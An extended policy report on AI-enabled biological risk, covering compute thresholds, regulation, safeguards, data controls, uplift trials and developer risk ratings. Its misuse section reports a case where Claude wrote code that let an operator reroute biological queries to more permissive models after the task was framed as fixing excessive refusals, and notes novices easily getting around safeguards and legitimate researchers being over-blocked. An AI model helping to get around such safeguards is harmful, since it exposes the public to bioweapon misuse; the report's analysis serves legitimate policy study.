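The usual rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

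The paper lists a more exact count of 40.3 billion parameters and estimates the compute at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the rule's result for that count.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Evo 2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, for models trained mainly on biological sequences (revoked) | 10^23 | About 22 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About 22 per cent of the threshold |
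| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | About 2 per cent of the threshold |

Evo 2 exceeded only the American federal threshold, which President Trump had revoked a month before the developers posted their paper in February 2025. The developers would have needed about four and a half times as much compute to reach the European threshold, and 44 times as much to reach the one in the state laws.

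The smaller version of Evo 2 shows how arbitrary a cut-off can be. Its developers trained it on 2.4 trillion tokens and call it a 7-billion-parameter model, but the paper's detailed table lists 6.5 billion parameters. The rule of thumb gives 1.01 × 10^23 FLOP with 7 billion parameters, just above the old American threshold, and 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP with 6.5 billion, just below it.

Training compute is a reasonable but crude guide to how dangerous a general-purpose model is, because models trained with more compute tend to be better at many tasks, including some dangerous ones. The danger of a specialised model depends much more on its training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people from its training data. Including them would have required very little extra compute, but it could have made the model considerably more useful for designing a human virus.

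Epoch AI reached a similar view of the field as a whole. It emphasizes compute less in biology than in its work on language models because the amount and quality of data seem to limit progress more. The compute estimates it could find ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so the smallest models used a millionth of the compute in the revoked threshold. Villalobos and Atanasov found earlier, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, that biological models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and that development then slowed notably. If the slowdown continues, few biological models will reach 10^26 FLOP soon.

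A model's size is also a poor guide to its ability. The project's software page, *Evo 2*, reports that a later version with 20 billion parameters performs as well as the 40-billion version and runs twice as fast. The essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* reports that in several classes of biological model, larger models do not consistently outperform smaller ones. Many developers also fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, which means adapting it with a smaller, specialised dataset. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey were made this way. Fine-tuning may take very little compute, even when it gives the model the ability its developers wanted.

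A threshold of 10^23 operations would still have some use as a first filter, because it is easy to apply before training begins and would cover Evo 2 and the largest versions of two protein models, ESM3 and xTrimo. But it would miss a small model trained on detailed measurements of a single dangerous virus, which might deserve more attention than any of them.

### Whether a DNA model is "general-purpose"

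A European regulator would also have to decide whether Evo 2 is a general-purpose model. Evo 2 was trained with more than enough compute to meet the threshold in the European Commission's guidelines, but a model must normally also generate language, images or video. Evo 2 generates strings of the letters A, C, G and T, which a computer stores as text but which are not language in the ordinary sense. On this criterion, even a much larger DNA model would not count as general-purpose.

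The criterion is only indicative. The Commission accepts that a model may qualify without meeting it if it shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Evo 2's developers claim "generalist prediction and design capabilities across all domains of life", which could support including it, although all its tasks concern genomes. The Commission chose language and images because they let a model do many unrelated things, and the guidelines give weather modelling as an example of a task too narrow to count, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, thought the passages that exclude narrow models despite their compute were probably the most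 important in the guidelines.

A DNA model therefore probably falls outside these rules, but this is not certain, because the guidelines are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a university has little reason to expect enforcement action over such a model.

Even if the Commission treated Evo 2 as a general-purpose model, few duties would apply. Developers who release such models under a free licence are exempt from most of the paperwork and mainly have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, neither of which concerns viruses. They would have to test for dangerous abilities only if the Commission also designated the model as a systemic risk, which requires its capabilities or impact to match those of the most advanced models. A DNA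 model might not meet that standard even if it were the best in the world at its own task.

The American state laws, which cover only general-use models trained on broad data, would probably exclude a DNA model whatever its size.

### Research policy and export controls

American research policy does not fill the gap. Training Evo 2 involved no pathogen that the select-agent rules cover, and the 2026 policy on high-risk research mostly exempts computational work. If a laboratory later used the model to design a virus and applied for a federal grant to grow it, the review would cover that experiment but not the people who trained the model or decided to release it.

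Export controls are also poorly suited to open-weight models, because governments designed them for goods and technology sent to a particular recipient abroad, and an open-weight model has no particular recipient. The Australia Group's control lists do not mention AI, and American export rules generally exclude software published for anyone to download.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on model weights, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose weights were not public. The rule would not have covered Evo 2, which was trained with fewer operations and has public weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A government could write a new control for a specific type of biological model. That might work against a company that sells access to such a model, but it would do little about one that people in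 many countries have already downloaded.

### How many models have safeguards

Developers have so few legal duties that safeguards depend largely on what they choose to do. Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers for biological models released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidates. Language models screened the titles and summaries, then the full papers, and extracted details of each model. This left 1,196 models, including advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 that can also help with biology. Researchers reviewed by hand the 72 most notable models and every entry that reported a safeguard.

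Only 3.2 per cent of the models had any documented safeguard, such as filtered training data, a block on harmful outputs or limits on who could use the model. Most of the models with a safeguard were advanced language models, 95 per cent of which had one. Of the other models, fewer than 20 (1.4 per cent) had one. Across the whole sample, 2.5 per cent had a risk assessment before release, and testing for risky abilities was reported for 2.3 per cent.

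These percentages probably overstate the problem. The language model that read the papers could have overlooked some safeguards, and the staff did not check the entries where it found none, except for the 72 notable models. However, the difference between 95 per cent and 1.4 per cent is too large for missed entries to explain. Many of the models may also need no safeguard. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts a model that only predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules in its lowest risk class. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio paid for both the survey and this report, so neither is wholly independent of the campaign for safeguards.

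RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 state-of-the-art AI biological tools for potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should examine them case by case. Some of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape immunity, and eight of the 13 were fully open source.

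The researchers chose these tools because they were advanced, so it doesn't follow that 23 per cent of all biological models are equally worrying. The ratings are also expert judgements about what a tool might enable. A catalogue can list a model's size, availability and safeguards without establishing what somebody could do with it (see the essay on empirical research).

RAND is developing a successor to the index and plans to update the new version continuously as new tools appear. It would publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. A calculator would let developers estimate the risk of their own model and find suitable safeguards, but a good score would not certify the model as safe.

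### Leaving dangerous data out

As a safeguard for their open model, Evo 2's developers removed from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. In their tests, the model handled these genomes poorly. Its scores did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses functioned, and when prompted to generate such proteins, it produced effectively random results. ESM3's developers made a similar choice for the open version of their model.

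Excluding data from training requires no monitoring of users and has very little effect on scientists who study bacteria, crops or human genes. It is a serious loss for those who study human viruses, because Evo 2 is of little use for working out how a virus might escape a vaccine. Several experts, including Evo 2's developers, question how long this protection would last once a model's weights are public.

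Each developer also decides for itself which data to exclude. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data are risky, so some developers make their best guess. The data they exclude stay on the internet, where other developers may use them.

### Tiered access to pathogen data

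Some scientists and lawyers therefore want to control certain data before anyone trains a model on them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, after a 2025 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting. They supported data controls in general, while a smaller group of nine proposed a detailed scheme with five "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

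| Level | Data | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Proof of the user's identity |
| 3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the particular use, in a secure computing environment |
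| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Screening of users in advance, in a secure computing environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already lets scientists analyse health records this way. Nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which would need much more computing power. A scientist who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not remove its weights from the environment.

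The scheme would cover only new data, but it would apply to every scientist who produced such data, whether or not the government funded the work. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Researchers would classify a project before collecting data, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal to a neutral body. If Congress did not act, the NIH could begin by applying the rules to its own grantees, as it did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

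About 1 per cent of biological data would face extra restrictions, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Pannu. The restrictions could cause serious problems for scientists who need that data. The NIH's committees on human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Secure environments are expensive, so the authors want public money to build one that small laboratories can use.

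Outbreaks are a harder case. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives. Someone would have to decide this within days, and the released data would describe a virus already spreading among people. The proposal also acknowledges that controls in one country would achieve little if laboratories elsewhere published the same measurements.

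The main scientific question is whether models need the restricted data. The scheme assumes that a model cannot easily learn how a virus behaves from its genome alone and needs laboratory results that link genetic changes to their effects. If so, restricting new data could work fairly well, because the experiments that produce it are slow, costly and few. But some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and huge numbers of viral sequences are public. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise from sequences, and they call for experiments that measure the effect of adding or removing particular datasets. It would be sensible to run those experiments before Congress puts detailed levels into law.

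### Managed access to models

Developers can also restrict access to the model itself by offering it only through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can then watch for unusual activity, and users cannot alter the model, remove its safeguards or pass it on, as they could if they downloaded the weights.

Carter and Butchello combine this distinction with four levels of risk. They based the framework on case studies, interviews and a workshop with experts. Anyone could download a model at the lowest level. At the second level, anyone could use the API, but only identifiable users with a link to a relevant institution could download the model. At the highest level, users would need a legitimate reason to use the API, and a specific project with supporting documents to obtain the full model.

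The framework's example of a second-level model is one trained on very diverse sequences that works across many forms of life, but whose designs nobody has tested in a laboratory. Evo 2, as its developers first presented it, nearly fits this description. Under the framework, they could have offered it to everyone through a website, as they did, but would have asked people to register with an institutional email address before downloading it.

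Some companies already work this way. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model of protein structure, online, and gives the weights to academic and other non-commercial users. Commercial interests partly explain this arrangement, but it shows that scientists will accept some checks.

An API can widen access, because users don't need powerful computers or much programming skill. But reviewers may need the full model to reproduce a result, and scientists may need it to build on the work. In a survey, Epoch AI counted at least 58 models that researchers had adapted from ESM-2, an open family of protein models. Some of those projects might never have begun if access to ESM-2 had required a strict approval process.

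The checks would also be unfair to some users. An established American university can easily prove that a scientist works there, while a new laboratory in the Global South may lack a well-known name or a long list of publications. Several people whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. Human review takes staff, which a university group may not have once its grant runs out. The report suggests shared platforms that would handle the checks for many developers.

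Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, also favour checking users, with three tiers inspired by banks' rules against money laundering. They argue that filters on requests and outputs suit biology badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. This is a strong argument against relying on filters alone, but a scientist with a real job and bad intentions would pass an identity check.

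### Rules based on what a model can do

A law could apply to any model with a dangerous ability, such as predicting which changes would make a pandemic virus spread more easily, regardless of the model's training compute or whether it is "general-purpose". Such a law would cover small university models as well as huge commercial ones, and exempt harmless models of any size. In principle, this is the best trigger because it is closest to the danger.

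Measuring the ability is difficult, and few developers test for it. The essay on empirical research suggests that people able to design such tests are scarce, and that most are still in training or in well-paid industry jobs. As with predictions about DNA orders, a convincing test might require making the dangerous virus. A legal duty to test every model would also place a heavy burden on universities, though most of their models pose little risk.

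Regulators could begin with warning signs that are easier to check. Carter and Butchello suggest asking whether a model learned from new experimental data, whether it produces designs unlike anything in nature, and whether it works across many organisms. A developer could answer these questions before training, just as it can estimate compute, and only models whose answers raised concern would need expensive tests. The answers would still be rough, and a regulator would need biologists to judge them.

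Even a good test of one model could miss what it can do in combination with others. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects scientists to send their questions to AI agents, which will run specialised biological models and explain the results in plain language. A regulator that tested Evo 2 alone would learn little about what an unskilled user could do with it through a capable language model.

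## Evidence on how much AI adds to biological-weapons risk

The gaps in these rules matter in practice only if AI gives a would-be attacker something that the internet, a textbook or a colleague does not. This uplift could come from a language model that helps a novice reproduce an existing weapon, saves a trained scientist time, or supplies expertise that a team lacks. It could also come from a biological model that produces a design no scientist would have found. The only large laboratory trial so far tested novices, so its results do not settle whether AI would help experts or produce new designs.

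### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

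The five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, without using a dangerous pathogen. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the safety filters that might have blocked some requests.

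Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be chance. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the group without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, but excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

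Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances. They put the probability that AI helped at about 86 per cent. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

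The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials when participants had to assemble DNA. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice may not know which answers to distrust. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone work with cells teaches things text does not. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

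### What a null result of this size can show

Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core sequence. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help beginners that much.

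The trial is poor evidence that AI had no effect. By the researchers' own calculation, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. The interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

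The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one continuous project. The researchers had also simplified some tasks, particularly DNA assembly. All of this made the work easier than a real attempt. But participants could not study outside the sessions and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined person could spend a year practising.

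The funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Each had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design. Registering the main outcome in advance and not telling the assessors who was in which group made it harder for anyone to bias the result.

### Newer models

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to a post by one of its authors published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. The researchers gave participants two new models partway through, but companies had released several more by the time the results appeared in February 2026. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. The author suggests running such trials about twice a year, and thinks the main obstacle to doing more is finding people who can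 organise them.

As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial using 2026 models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies from 2023 onwards. The other two laboratory trials it lists had only eight and ten participants. The smaller trial found no evidence of uplift. In the larger one, the AI group did better, but each group had only five people, so the result proves very little.

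Researchers have found much larger effects when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and design tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time, so this comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to experts. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many of the novices had not learned to use them well.

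Nearly 90 per cent of the participants in that study reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the companies' safeguards. The models were again from 2025, so this does not show how well newer safeguards work.

AI models' test scores have kept rising. Human experts scored 21.1 per cent on 107 text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and failed experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, ranks Beam among the best models on this test but cautions that the test does not measure whether someone using the model would succeed in the laboratory. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites work in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA, a task closer to a whole project than answering a set of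 questions is.

2026 models probably help novices more than those of mid-2025 did. But higher test scores are a weak basis for estimating how much more, because the earlier models already scored well on virology tests when beginners using them failed to finish the work.

### People who already know some biology

A trained biologist starts with much of the practical skill that the novices lacked, and can more easily recognise a bad answer. The September review suggests that experts may use AI to work in a neighbouring field. A virologist who knows little about DNA design, for instance, could get help with that part of a project. The FBI's main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a scientist at an American army laboratory, though he died before any trial.

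Early tests found little sign that AI helped experts. In 2024, Anthropic's controlled trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift. In a later trial, reported in the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its report on the model's abilities and safety tests), biologists with PhDs planned a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Those who used AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable.

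The evidence is thinnest for experts, who would need the least help, because no published trial has measured how much AI helps them in a laboratory. METR explains in a post that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the research is new. A realistic test could also produce dangerous knowledge.

### The developers' own ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological capability under its safety framework, and turned on stronger safeguards. It did so as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this.

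Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. CB-2 covers new weapons.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not reaching CB-2.

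By then Anthropic had reworded CB-2. The old version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one covers only models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification and not a change of substance, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others.

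The worry seems justified. A model that made a team of specialists twice as fast without replacing any of them might have crossed the old threshold but probably would not cross the new one. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers is close to what the old wording described.

Outsiders have done little to check these judgements in public. The June card mentions testing by METR, but apparently in support of a different finding. MCNAIR used only public evidence to review the later finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Its reviewers noted that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work and are difficult for others to repeat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, describes it as an advance in scientific reasoning, so the question of whether a model has reached CB-2 is likely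 to come up again with each release.

Safeguards can also fail in places that a rating does not cover. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors evaluate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself.

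### The requests that Anthropic investigated

Trials and ratings assess how a model could help an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a rare account of what some biologists actually asked a model for, describing five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and scientists, and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

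One case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer its models. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biological questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for that change because the operator had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

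In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to older, weaker ones, and Anthropic thought the help they gave was mostly clerical.

The filters let much of the other work through. A customer of a different reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and one of them told it to keep the toxins' identity vague in progress reports. Anthropic had built its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, but these projects involved trained scientists and new molecules.

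Intent was hard to judge because almost every request had a legitimate explanation. Weakening a virus for a vaccine and preserving its harmful traits may require studying the same genes. Asking the scientists about their intent might not have helped, since many who worked in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic's suspicions often came from surrounding facts, such as a military institute or a hidden location, most of which are unavailable to a filter that checks one request at a time.

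Hiding a location is ambiguous evidence of a user's intent, because people in regions that Anthropic does not serve have to do it to use Claude for any purpose. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) overstates these cases, since Anthropic did not block all of the work or establish that anyone wanted a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told the newspaper that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools this capable. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion for its most advanced biological functions. The cases are decent evidence that filters alone cannot sort good projects from bad ones. They are much weaker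 evidence of how many weapons projects exist, because Anthropic chose the five cases and outsiders cannot examine the conversations.

### Viruses designed with AI

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI models called Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 could infect and kill *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Some of the 16 differed considerably from any known natural virus, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus on which the designs were based. The researchers hope that such viruses could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

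The result made the Trieste experts' cautious view from early 2024 outdated. In Geneva in August 2026, Ambassador Meyer cited recent reports of such work.

The 2025 work provides little evidence about human pathogens. The virus it started from has one of the smallest genomes known, and biologists have studied it for decades. Viruses that infect people face a far more complicated host and its immune system. As with Evo 2, the developers had left human viruses out of the training data. The team could find the 16 working designs because testing a virus on bacteria is quick, cheap and safe. Nobody can test hundreds of designs on people, and results in cell cultures or animals imperfectly predict how a virus would spread between humans.

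Even so, about one design in twenty worked, a high rate for whole genomes written by a computer, and this weakens the argument that AI designs will nearly always fail. The main uncertainty is whether a model with the right data could do something similar for a more complex virus.

### How much protection the practical barriers give

Sceptics point out that a design or a plan is a small part of a weapon. Someone still has to make the agent, produce enough of it, keep it alive or active, and spread it. Hong and colleagues' trial supports this view, since about 94 per cent of the novices did not complete even three simplified tasks in a laboratory already equipped for them. The Soviet biological-weapons programme needed tens of thousands of people. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, yet its attempted biological attacks are not known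 to have killed anyone.

Past attacks are a limited guide, though, because there have been too few to estimate a reliable rate and they happened without AI. Better advice might have changed the outcome if the attackers failed for lack of knowledge, but it would have made much less difference if they lacked equipment, patience or practical skill. These causes are rarely easy to separate in the historical record.

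The usual reply to the sceptics is that a government that waits for a trial to show large uplift will still be writing its rules when the next models come out. Four new frontier models appeared during an eight-week trial, while the American policy on DNA screening arrived 15 months late and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. METR's post similarly argues that companies should start developing filters before a trial shows that they need them, because a working filter can take months to develop.

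This is a good argument for preparing early, but it does not show which rules to prepare. Rules written for a danger that turns out to be small would still have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that some legitimate users' biology requests to Fable 5 are blocked and sent to a less capable model, which it accepts because misuse could be catastrophic. A vaccine researcher who gets a worse answer might reasonably want better evidence of the danger.

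Commercial developments may also weaken some of the barriers. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has bought a drug-discovery company and that OpenAI has partnered with the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. Some experts consulted for the scan had noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because the two companies had become more cautious. If those efforts resume and extend to automated laboratories, a user could have machines do some of the manual work that most of the novices failed at in 2025.

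## Proposals for coordinated government action and the objections to them

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said that biological weapons were the possible misuse of AI he took most seriously. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he called the danger "not yet realised". He said AI might give unsophisticated terrorists a capability that many have long wanted and found hard to get, and might also generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which is meant to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

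McCallum sees intelligence that outsiders do not, so his view deserves some weight. But the press reports mention no case in which AI helped anyone make a biological weapon. Most of the organisations that want governments to act also argue mainly from where the technology seems to be heading.

### The main proposals

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in 2022 to recommend ways to keep the United States ahead in the field. NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) is mostly about competition with China and recommends at least $15 billion in public money over five years. Its section on preventing harm describes the government's present tools as blunt and reactive, and proposes putting most of the country's biosafety and biosecurity rules under one new body.

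A month earlier, the US National Academies published their own study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, the study recommends an "if-then" approach instead of blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Under this approach, officials name a warning sign in advance and decide what they will do if it appears.

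In a short list of requests to Congress in September 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative endorsed the commission's idea of a new body and asked for biosecurity reviews before agencies fund risky research (NTI, 2025). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a briefing for lawmakers, is narrower and recommends legislation only against the accidental or deliberate creation of pathogens that could cause mass deaths around the world.

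The broadest programme appears in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard Belfer Center report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and published in August 2026. It argues that a country can discourage biological attacks by making them less likely to succeed. About a quarter of its principal recommendations concern prevention, and the rest cover detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding and recovering.

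An international group reached some of the same conclusions. INHR, a non-profit with offices in the United States and Geneva, runs a dialogue on military AI with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The dialogue's working group on AI and biotechnology, formed in May 2024, led to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), a list of 20 measures that the United Nations posted for the Convention's meeting that December.

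### One office in charge

Several federal departments share responsibility for American biosafety and biosecurity, and NSCEB found that many of the agencies regard the work as peripheral to their main job. Laboratories undergo separate inspections that cover the same questions on different schedules. Officials took 13 years to update the guidance on screening DNA orders and 10 years to update the policies on dual-use research.

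The organisations agree that somebody should be in charge, but they disagree about who.

| Organisation | Where it would place responsibility |
|---|---|
| NSCEB | A coordinating office in the White House, and a new body in the Commerce Department to oversee the rules |
| NTI | A new, independent agency for human, animal and plant health |
| Belfer Center | A federal body to set standards for AI testing, an office for biological data, and a coordinating team in the health department |
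| INHR | One official point of contact in each country |

The commission chose the Commerce Department because the department promotes innovation and already contains NIST. The new body would take over the select-agent programme, enforce DNA screening and fund new safety tools. It would also collect reports of near misses without assigning blame, as aviation authorities do.

However, a department that wants American biotechnology companies to grow may be reluctant to refuse their requests when it also regulates them. Most federal expertise on pathogens is also in the health and agriculture departments. NTI's independent agency would avoid the conflict of interest, but the government would have to build it from scratch.

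A president can appoint a coordinator, but only Congress can move powers it has assigned by statute, such as those over select agents. Members of the current Congress have introduced a bill to create the White House office. Coordination alone would not close the main gaps, because a new agency that inherited today's rules would have no more authority than current agencies over a privately funded company designing a virus on a computer.

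The commission does suggest one new power that might help, which is to license all laboratories at the two highest containment levels, presumably including private ones. This would bring the United States closer to Canada's system for laboratory work, but it would still not cover the design stage.

### Shared tests for AI models

AI companies test their models for biological dangers in different ways, and much of this testing is voluntary. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security complains that the government has not told the companies which biological risks matter most to national security. One company could spend months measuring whether its model explains known pathogens while another studies only new ones, and a regulator would have trouble comparing the results.

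The Belfer Center report proposes compulsory pre-release testing, misuse monitoring and incident reporting for advanced models. Its threshold combines computing power with biological capability and also covers automated laboratories, so it could include a modest biological model that becomes dangerous when someone connects it to other tools. INHR likewise recommends testing models together with the robots and software people use with them.

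Companies that accept independent audits and other safeguards might receive tax credits, an advantage in government purchasing, or some protection from lawsuits. Protection from lawsuits makes sense only if the official test for receiving it is a good one, because a company that no longer fears paying for harm has less reason to look for risks the test doesn't cover.

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that government-licensed private auditors do the checking. The government would define the safety results it wanted, and NIST or its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write the technical standards. This goes further than the Illinois audits, which measure a company against its own promises. The proposal would need an act of Congress, because CAISI cannot currently require tests or block releases.

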